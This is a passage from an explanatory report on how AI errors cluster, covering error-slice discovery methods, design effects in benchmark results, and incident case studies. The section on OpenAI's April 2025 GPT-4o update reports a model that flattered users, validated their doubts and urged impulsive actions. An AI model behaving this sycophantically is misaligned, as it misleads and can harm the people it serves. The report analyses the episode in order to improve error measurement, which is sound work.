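If γ is zero, the groups depend only on the content of the photographs. A larger γ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of mistake. One group might then consist of photographs of empty skies whose true label is "no bird" but which the model labels "bird".

The user can now rank the groups by error rate and inspect the worst. To describe a group, Domino averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average vector for all photographs with the group's most common true label. This removes what the group shares with those photographs. Domino then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder.

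### Success rates on known groups

Researchers can't tell how many failing groups a method has missed unless they know which groups exist. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test cases with known failing groups, using photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. Their method, Domino, correctly identified 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on how the researchers had created the group. In one comparison on photographs, using vectors from outside networks instead of the tested model's own internal values improved the result by nearly 15 percentage points, which fits the concern about features that a model learns to ignore.

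*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does better than Domino on a narrower class of models, networks that first predict concepts with human names, such as "blonde hair", and then derive the final answer from those concepts. It groups errors by the concepts that contributed to them. The method was tested on four image datasets with two known failing groups each. On average, 78–100% of the ten most typical members of the best-matching group belonged to the known group, compared with 41–86% for Domino on the same models.

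These percentages don't show how much of each known group a method found. A method could score 100% by finding ten typical members of a group of a thousand. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers use this score because a method may split one known group into several or merge two into one, so the share recovered would depend on the rules for matching the method's groups to the known ones. The score is enough for a developer who wants examples to examine, but it doesn't give the group's error rate or share of traffic.

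Language models are harder to map because their tasks vary so much. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) started with 4,900 school mathematics problems that people had already labelled by skill, covering 49 skills. They excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier and looked for skills where a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%.

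The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these skills from the wrong answers. A grading model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the problems a model got wrong and asked what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across models and datasets. An established method that clusters vectors never averaged more than 3.25. The researchers judged that descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important, so an automatic report of a model's weaknesses may well be too vague to act on.

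A little human help can make the search easier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London. GPT-5 also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, so it may be confusing cold places with northern ones. In the paper's method, a program proposes similar examples and a person confirms whether each one belongs to the same group of errors.

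They tested the program on online comments that people had already labeled by group. For comments tagged "disagree", it judged membership correctly 85.8% of the time after learning from 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions, probably because the comments within them share more vocabulary. Similarly, the insurer would probably find it easier to define a group of letters about burst pipes than one of confusing letters.

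### Training data as a shared cause

Finding a failing group doesn't show why the model fails on it. A model might do badly on letters about burst pipes because its training data contained few of them, or because such letters are longer. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the training data, train the model again and see which inputs are affected.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers took a set of trivia questions and deleted every document relevant to them from a large collection of web text, about 30% of the collection. They trained one model on the full collection and another on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so removing the documents caused errors on the facts they contained. On questions that had only ever had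 a few relevant documents, the first model already did badly, and the second did about as badly.

This fits the theoretical result of Kalai and colleagues on facts that appear only once. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents consistently helped models learn facts and that removing them consistently hindered learning. But models failed to learn some facts even with the added documents and learned others despite the deletions, so a developer can't list a model's errors just by counting documents.

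A model can also learn a misleading shortcut from its training data. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits, using data in which 90% of the pairs of 1s were red. The model then tended to fail on pairs of 1s that weren't red, which it had rarely seen in training. In those failures, it usually recognized both digits correctly but got the sum wrong. The collapsed-lung model probably learned to rely on chest drains in a similar way.

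To create failing groups for Domino's test cases, Eyuboglu and colleagues made some groups rare in training, gave others a misleading association and gave others wrong labels. For the models they actually trained, they kept only the cases in which accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the chosen group. Their results therefore show that these changes can produce failing groups, but not how often they do.

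Later training can improve a model's predictions on some types of text while making them worse on others. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. For one Llama 2 model, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.9 to 13.9 on a broad mixture of documents. But the chat versions predicted some kinds of dialogue better than the originals. A developer would have to check the results on dialogue as well as the overall score to see both changes.

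### Why the worst groups look worse than they are

A search for failing groups picks out the groups with the most errors, and some of those errors are due to chance. Suppose the insurer's reviewer checks 20 summaries from each of the 200 templates and flags every template with three or more errors. The table shows what she would find on average in two situations, both with an overall error rate of about 3%.

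| | Every template fails 3% of the time | 10 templates fail 20% of the time, 190 fail 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Templates flagged | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| Error rate in the summaries she checked | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| Error rate on new letters from the same templates | 3.0% | 17.4% |

In the first situation, the model has no weak spots, but about four templates appear to fail at five times the overall rate. In the second, eight of the ten bad templates are flagged along with one or two ordinary ones, and the measured error rate is still too high. The reviewer can't tell from the flagged templates alone which situation applies.

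A reviewer can find out whether a template was flagged by chance by checking new summaries from it, because the luck that got it flagged doesn't carry over to them. She needs to check a reasonable number, since even if 20 new summaries from one template contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 14%. She could also split her original sample, using one half to find the groups and the other half to measure their error rates. That requires no extra checking, but it makes small groups harder to find.

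Konforti and colleagues group only the model's errors, so every example in a group is a failure and the group has no meaningful error rate. To estimate one, a reviewer would have to turn the group's description into a rule, such as "men with blonde hair", and apply it to new examples, including ones the model gets right.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to good practice. It uses a language model to describe the skill each test question requires, and sorts the questions into a tree of increasingly narrow skills without looking at which answers were wrong. It then searches the tree for skills on which accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. For example, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that required using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

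Zeng and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for the number of skills they examined. At the usual 5% level, tests on 200 groups whose accuracy is exactly at the threshold could produce up to ten false alarms. But they also set aside separate questions and placed them in the tree afterwards. In the weak groups, accuracy on these new questions was also generally below the threshold, which is much better evidence than the original tests. *CASPER* (2026) describes an older method, Slice Finder, which searches overlapping combinations of attributes and also uses significance tests. Because it tries so many combinations, it is especially important to check its results on fresh data.

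Another approach is to write new inputs that should trigger the same failure. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. For example, if an agent finishes an analysis but does not save the report, the system writes new tasks that also require a saved file but involve different data or formats. It then runs the same agent on them and checks whether the mistake recurs. A mistake counts as the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three. If it never recurs, the system attributes it to the original task.

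Testing whether a mistake recurs on new tasks guards against treating an isolated error as a pattern, but it doesn't give an error rate. The system counts a task if the mistake occurs on any attempt, and the experiments used three attempts per task. If an agent made a mistake on 30% of attempts, independently each time, the mistake would appear at least once in 66% of tasks. With three new tasks, the mistake would then have a 73% chance of being labelled as general behaviour. Huang and colleagues derived 536 descriptions of shared mistakes from 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and supporting software. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. These percentages measure how well the descriptions fit known failures, not how often the mistakes happen in use.

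Chance differences between groups also inflate estimates of ρ. If every template fails 3% of the time, ρ between summaries from the same template is 0. But the failure rates measured in samples of 20 per template still vary, with a variance of p(1 − p)/20. A reviewer who attributed all of that variance to the templates would report a ρ of 1/20, or 0.05, and a design effect of 1.95 for groups of 20. She would conclude that her 400 summaries from 20 templates were equivalent to only about 205 independent ones, when they were equivalent to 400. An estimate of ρ has to subtract the variation expected from chance, and it should use groups chosen before anyone looked at the errors.

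## How strongly errors cluster in published test results

In many published tests, questions come in groups, such as several questions about one reading passage or the same question in several languages. Because these groups are fixed before any model takes the test, researchers with the question-by-question results can calculate how much clustering widens the margin of error without first searching the results for errors that occur together.

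### Passages and translations

In 2024, Miller calculated standard errors that allow for groups of related questions on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests. DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and RACE-H has 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages. MGSM gives each of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The standard error that allowed for these groups was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H and 1.88 times on MGSM.

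Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error on its score grows from 0.9 points to 2.6. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

Miller doesn't report ρ, but it follows approximately from the design effect. Every MGSM problem appears in ten languages, so

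ρ ≈ (3.53 − 1)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.28

and ten versions of a problem are worth about 2.8 independent problems. The same calculation gives 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H, if every passage in a test has the same number of questions. Uneven passages would lower both values. If DROP's size-weighted average were 32 questions per passage rather than the plain mean of 16, its ρ would be about 0.27. Larger groups explain only part of the difference between the two reading tests, because groups of 16 with RACE-H's ρ would have a design effect of only about 2.4.

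### Questions generated from one rule

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and their errors may now cluster differently. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, measured clustering separately for about 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released earlier that year. The test questions are about what a technician should check when a building's monitoring system raises an alert. In one question, a chiller has been off for three hours but still draws more than 5 kilowatts, and the right answer is that its oil heater may be on. A program generated 5,180 of the questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule.

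The paper reports an average ρ of 0.896, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130, but its other figures don't fit these. With a ρ of 0.9, a model that got 75% of questions right would get almost every question right on some rules and almost every question wrong on others, and its scores on individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. The actual standard deviation averaged 22 points, and only 7.3% of the scores were exactly 0% or 100%.

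The paper also gives intervals calculated from the scores on whole rules, and these are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. That implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The researchers may have calculated the reliability of a rule's average score instead of ρ. With 44 questions per rule and a ρ of 0.2, that reliability is

(44 × 0.2)/(1 + 43 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

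which is close to the number they report.

A design effect of 10 is still enough to change the paper's conclusions. One analysis rated the models on head-to-head results, as in chess, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling individual questions. It put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of GPT-5.4. When the researchers treated each rule as one observation, they found no significant difference between any of the four closest leading models.

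The errors may cluster because models match a familiar rule to an answer without checking whether the rule's conditions are met. When the researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions, changing "above" to "below", the original answer no longer applied, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. A model that works this way will tend to get questions about the same rule right or wrong together.

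### Tests with no recorded groups

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for related questions without grouping them in advance. On four tests, each with results from 8 to 14 models, they treated two questions as similar if the same models did well on both. They compared these results with a version in which they had randomly shuffled each model's results among the questions. Questions were more similar in the real results than in the shuffled ones.

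This is weaker evidence of clustering than it may seem, because shuffling also removes the tendency of a hard question to be hard for every model. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce the result. The method also compares questions across several models, so it does not estimate ρ for any one of them.

The researchers also tested whether model rankings depend on how much weight each question gets. When they based the weights on clusters of similar questions, some models moved by as many as five places. When they tried 100,000 random sets of weights, a model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the tests. On ANLI, which tests whether a statement follows from a short text, the top two models swapped places in about half of those sets.

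Those swaps can happen even if the questions are independent. Statisticians use random weights like these, in a method called the Bayesian bootstrap, to reproduce the sampling error of independent observations. With 1,200 independent questions and an accuracy of 60%, the highest and lowest accuracies in 100,000 draws would be about 12 percentage points apart. The top two models on ANLI probably just had nearly equal scores.

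The paper has more useful evidence about causes, drawn from ANLI, which includes notes in which people explain why a model got a question wrong, for example that it might not know mathematics. Questions with similar notes were more likely than others to have similar results, but questions with similar wording were not. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two problems that have different stories but similar scores across models because both need several steps of proportional reasoning. An analyst who groups questions by topic could therefore put related failures in different groups and underestimate the design effect.

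*BenchScope* (2026) extends the concern about rankings to whole tests, using a leaderboard that averages six tests for 4,576 models. Removing MMLU-Pro, which has a correlation of 0.96 with another of the six, dropped the leader to fourth place. Moderate random changes to the tests' weights in the average produced a different leader 19% of the time. These correlations between tests, measured across many models, affect which model comes first, but not the margin of error on one model's error rate.

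### Small correlations in large groups

MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions are also grouped into 14 subjects, with an average of about 859 questions in each. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, used these groups to check how well the test separates neighbouring models in a top ten. For each pair of models, a question scores 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the test has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. When all questions were treated as independent, 4 of the 9 pairs were unresolved. Adjusting for the grouping by subject raised this to 6.

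The median ρ was only 0.001, but each question shares its subject with 858 others, so the small correlations add up to a design effect of 1.9. Between the fourth and fifth models, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. Between the fifth and sixth, ρ was 0.0067 and the design effect was 6.7.

With a ρ of 0.036, the questions in one subject are equivalent to at most 1/0.036, or about 28, independent questions, however many there are. The limit for 14 subjects is about 390, and MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions are already equivalent to about 382, so adding questions to those subjects would hardly help. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that 433 independent questions would have been enough to detect. With the clustering, detecting it takes 13,621 questions, or about 16 subjects of the same size.

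These values of ρ describe differences between two models' scores, and they depend on how closely the models are related. In five of the nine pairs, the two models' results had a correlation of at least 0.75, and the design effect was at most 1.9. In the other four, the correlation was below 0.6 and the design effect ranged from 3.5 to 31.5. Several of the top models are variants of one another and have almost the same strong and weak subjects, so most of the variation between subjects cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

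The median of 0.001 is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly one model's own errors cluster. If a model averaged 70% and its subject scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, its ρ would be about 0.05 and its design effect about 42.

By Abadie and colleagues' argument, the unadjusted count of 4 is right if only these 14 subjects matter, while the count of 6 is appropriate for someone who will also use the models on other subjects.

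The count also depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Kotawala got 4 again with random groups, as expected. Splitting each subject in half gave 5, because that calculation ignores the correlation between the two halves. Grouping questions by how many of the ten models answered them correctly gave 9, but this uses the results to define the groups. Most of the models were open-weight ones with about 70 billion parameters, well behind today's best.

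### Prompts used once and prompts used twenty times

Adjusting for clusters sometimes makes almost no difference. On Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares the ordinary standard errors of these votes with standard errors that allow for any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The typical ratio between the two was 1.000, and it was below 1.001 for 99% of model pairs.

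People on the site rarely send a prompt that someone else has already used, so almost every group contains a single vote. The design effect is then 1 whatever the value of ρ. The result doesn't show that several votes on one prompt would be independent, and it doesn't cover other possible groups, such as all the votes cast by one person.

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), Żatuchin asked four models 120 questions five times each, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, and recorded whether each answer named a person. The correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

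This calculation pools the four models. Each answer shares its prompt with 19 others, of which 4 come from the same model and 15 from different ones, so the pooled ρ is roughly

(4 × ρ within a model + 15 × ρ between models)/19

A correlation of 0.7 within each model and 0.14 between models would produce the reported value, so a single model's errors could be much more correlated than 0.258. The study is also evidence about how answers cluster rather than how errors do, because naming a person isn't an error.

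ρ also varied within the study. The design effect was 2.3 for Polish prompts and 8.9 for Baltic ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.07 and 0.41. In the Baltic countries, the models named someone in 56% of answers about estate agents but only 1.5% of answers about insurance brokers. The corresponding rates in Poland, 44% and 25%, were much closer together.

Repeated runs of one model at temperature zero are an extreme case of clustering. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios with 30 runs each, or 6,750 runs in total. The runs on a scenario hardly varied, so counting each run as a separate observation would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

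### Why the design effects differ so much

The table compares these results with the repeated ratings from Zhang and Martinez. The ρ values for Miller and for De Silva and colleagues are the approximations derived above.

| Source | Cluster | Outputs per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GYROval* | Runs on one scenario | 30 | Close to 1 | About 30 |
| Zhang and Martinez | Ratings of one answer by one model | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 5.5–9.4 |
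| Żatuchin | Answers to one prompt, four models pooled | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Miller, MGSM | One problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| Miller, DROP | Questions on one passage | 16 on average | Up to 0.54 | 9.3 |
| Miller, RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 3.3 on average | Up to 0.09 | 1.2 |
| De Silva and colleagues | Questions from one rule | 44 on average | About 0.2 (reported as 0.896) | About 10 (reported as 40) |
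| Kotawala, median pair | Questions in one subject, difference between two models | 859 on average | 0.001 | 1.9 |
| Kotawala, fourth and fifth models | Questions in one subject, difference between two models | 859 on average | 0.036 | 31.5 |
| *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* | Votes on one prompt | About 1 | Unknown | 1.0 |

ρ tends to be highest when the outputs in a cluster have the most in common. Repeated runs share the whole input, while translations share a problem and questions on a passage share only some of what the model has to read. Two questions in the same subject may share little more than a label. But broad groups are usually large, so the design effect doesn't fall in step with ρ. The two largest in the table, about 30 and 31.5, come from nearly identical runs in groups of 30 and from weakly related questions in groups of 859.

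### From test questions to traffic

Test designers choose how large a test's groups are. MGSM has ten questions per problem because it uses ten languages, and with two languages and the same ρ its design effect would have been about 1.3. The design effects in the table would apply to a company's traffic only if its reviewer happened to sample in groups of the same size.

The values of ρ transfer to other tests a little better, but they also depend on what each test includes. The program behind the maintenance test generated more questions for rules with more possible triggers, regardless of how often those rules apply in real buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% when questions were weighted equally, 75.9% when rules were weighted equally, and 73.5% when equipment types were weighted equally.

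Test authors can raise or lower ρ. Ailem and colleagues note that ANLI's creators worked hard to make its questions diverse, which probably lowers ρ. Generating many prompts from a few templates, as Kaur describes, has the opposite effect. Traffic can contain groups of related outputs that none of these tests include, such as the replies in one long chat.

Suppose the insurer's reviewer uses a ρ from the table for her 20 folders of 20 summaries. With RACE-H's 0.09, the design effect would be 2.7, and her 400 summaries would be equivalent to about 148 independent ones. With DROP's 0.54, it would be 11.3, and they would be equivalent to about 36. Both values come from questions about passages of text, which are about the closest published match to her task. To choose between them, she would have to check several summaries from each of many of her own templates.

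## Reports from systems in use

Companies seldom publish such checks on their own traffic. Most public information about failures in deployed AI systems comes from incident reports, such as recall filings, regulators' letters and developers' accounts of what went wrong. These reports often identify what a group of failures had in common, but they rarely include the number of similar outputs that were correct.

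### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around it while children were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation based on one media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents before. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 similar incidents. That day, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times.

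Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and had updated all of them between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

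Every car ran the same software, so the mistake could recur wherever one of them came upon a stopped school bus. Waymo's overall safety figures did not reveal this. When it announced the recall, the company said it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also cited a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes of all kinds in a statement to CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Both figures can be right, because passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, adds that most of the company's mileage came from earlier software. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, before the faulty release existed.

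A random sample of the cars' driving, scored for traffic violations, would probably have missed the fault too. The published figures allow only a rough calculation. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that its cars encounter school buses "thousands" of times a week. If that means 5,000, the cars met one school bus every 400 miles. Koopman puts the Austin fleet at 200 cars, about a fifteenth of the total. That suggests around 3,000 encounters in Austin during the nine weeks between the release's wide deployment and the end of the fix. Nineteen incidents in 3,000 encounters is a failure rate of about 0.6%.

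At that rate, 400 miles of driving drawn at random would include one school bus on average and have less than a 1% chance of including a violation. A random sample of 400 school bus encounters would have about a 90% chance of including a violation. These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because some of the encounters may have been with moving buses and the 19 incidents are only the recorded ones.

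Koopman, a critic of the company with about 30 years in autonomous vehicle safety, compares Waymo with human drivers by violations per vehicle. Austin had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's 200 cars, or 12%, against roughly 1% for the city's human drivers. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a taxi that drives all day meets far more buses than a private car. Koopman's point about repetition is stronger. According to the school district's police, about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. A ticket may make a human driver more careful, but a ticket for one Waymo car has no effect on the others until the company changes the software they all run.

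### Incidents after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

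The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. People were probably also more likely to report incidents once the problem was in the news.

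Some later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes one such incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

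Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit many of the earlier videos either, because the cars in them never visibly slowed down. A reviewer would find all these failures, whatever their causes, by checking every kind of encounter with a stopped school bus, but would miss some by searching only for cars that stopped and then tried to get out of the way.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they might drive at speed into closed lanes in freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists one incident near Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 incidents fell on two days, so a reviewer who checked all the driving on a few other days could have found none. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA (2026), the software in such incidents may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards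 or failed to recognize the construction zone.

### A ChatGPT update that reached everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

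ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave them all the same default personality, so a random sample of its replies would almost certainly have included some from this model. The problem was that OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also used ratings of this kind to train the update, so even a larger trial was unlikely to expose the sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

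A reviewer who scored replies for sycophancy might still have missed the change in a monthly total. Suppose 2% of replies were normally sycophantic and the update raised this to 10% for four days. The rate for the whole of April would be about 3.1%. If she scored 400 random replies, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.7 points, so she couldn't confidently tell this from an ordinary month. But about 53 of the 400 would come from those four days, and she could expect about five of those to be sycophantic, compared with about seven of the other 347. Chance alone would seldom produce that difference. To see it, she'd have to record the date of each reply and compare the periods before and after each update.

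### Faults in the servers and the product

A fault in the equipment that runs a model can also cause errors across its outputs, even if the model's weights are sound. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September 2025. One inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

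From 5 August, the remaining fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

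Suppose each session has 20 messages and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server. If the system routes every message independently, about 15% of sessions contain at least one misrouted message. If it keeps each session on one server, only 0.8% of sessions are affected, but every message in them is misrouted. A reviewer who draws 400 messages at random has a 96% chance of including a misrouted one under either kind of routing. If she reads 20 whole sessions instead, she still has a 96% chance with independent routing, but only a 15% chance when sessions stay on one server.

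The share of requests affected also differs from the share of people affected. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%, so a company that checked outputs from Google's service would almost certainly have found no sign of it.

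Misrouted messages didn't always get bad answers, which would have made the fault even harder to see in an overall error rate. If the error rate was 15% for misrouted messages and 5% for the rest, the overall rate would have been 5.08% in early August and 6.6% in the worst hour. An estimate from 400 outputs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so even the larger rise could be mistaken for chance. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

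Claude Code had further problems in spring 2026, which Anthropic traced to changes in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions and became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

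A test that starts every task in a new session can't detect this kind of fault, however many tasks it includes. A random sample of live replies would include some from resumed sessions, but the reviewer would need to know how long each session had been idle to see the pattern.

Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring. From 4 March to 7 April, it used less reasoning by default, and from 16 to 20 April, its system prompt included an instruction to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the shorter text, but one score fell by 3% in a broader set of tests that Anthropic ran later. Because the three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, users' complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. A single error rate for March and April would also have combined the effects of all three changes.

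### What incident reports can't measure

Incident reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. They can prove that a type of failure occurs, and Waymo's filing gives the date of the software release that caused one. But a pattern in the reports may come from how people detect failures. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and Koopman suspects that many more incidents happened in places without such cameras. If so, the reports are concentrated in Austin partly because its buses have cameras.

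Reports of failures alone also can't provide ρ, because it depends on how much the failure rate differs between groups, and calculating those rates requires the successes as well. Even a breakdown by share of traffic isn't quite enough. In OpenAI's account of its models' goblin habit, the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. If q is the share of all responses that mention goblins, the rate is 26.7q for Nerdy responses and 0.34q for the rest. The correlation between two responses from the same one of these groups is then

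ρ = (0.025 × 26.7² + 0.975 × 0.34² − 1) × q²/[q(1 − q)] ≈ 16.9q/(1 − q)

If 1% of all responses mention goblins, the correlation ρ is about 0.17. If only 0.1% do, ρ is about 0.017, even though the mentions are just as concentrated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but q, the share of all responses that mention goblins, can't be calculated from a percentage increase either.

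NHTSA asked Waymo for some of the missing information in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and the date, location and software version for every known incident. With complete answers, an analyst could calculate the rate of known incidents per encounter for each car, and roughly for each city. To compare software versions, the analyst would also need the dates of encounters without a known incident.

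## Stratified sampling of a model's outputs

An analyst with counts for every group, like the ones NHTSA requested, can also use them to decide which outputs to check. The insurer's log records which of the 200 templates each October letter followed, so the reviewer can take two random summaries from every folder instead of opening 20 folders. If the model always fails on 6 templates and never on the others, she will find exactly 12 bad summaries among her 400 each time she repeats the exercise, and will always report the true rate of 3%.

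This method is stratified sampling. The reviewer divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose stratum h contains a share Wₕ of all outputs, and a share p̂ₕ of the outputs she checks there are wrong. Her estimate of the overall error rate weights each stratum by its share of the population:

p̂ = Σ Wₕp̂ₕ

Each p̂ₕ averages to the stratum's true error rate, pₕ, so p̂ averages to the true overall rate. The samples are independent, so their variances add. With nₕ checks in stratum h, and with each stratum much larger than the sample from it,

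Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

In the template example every pₕ is 0 or 1, so every term is zero.

### Why differences between strata drop out

A simple random sample can mislead the reviewer in two ways. It may happen to include too many letters from the bad templates, or it may happen to include unlucky letters within a template. The textbook variance splits into a part for each:

p(1 − p)/n = (1/n) × [Σ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ) + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)²]

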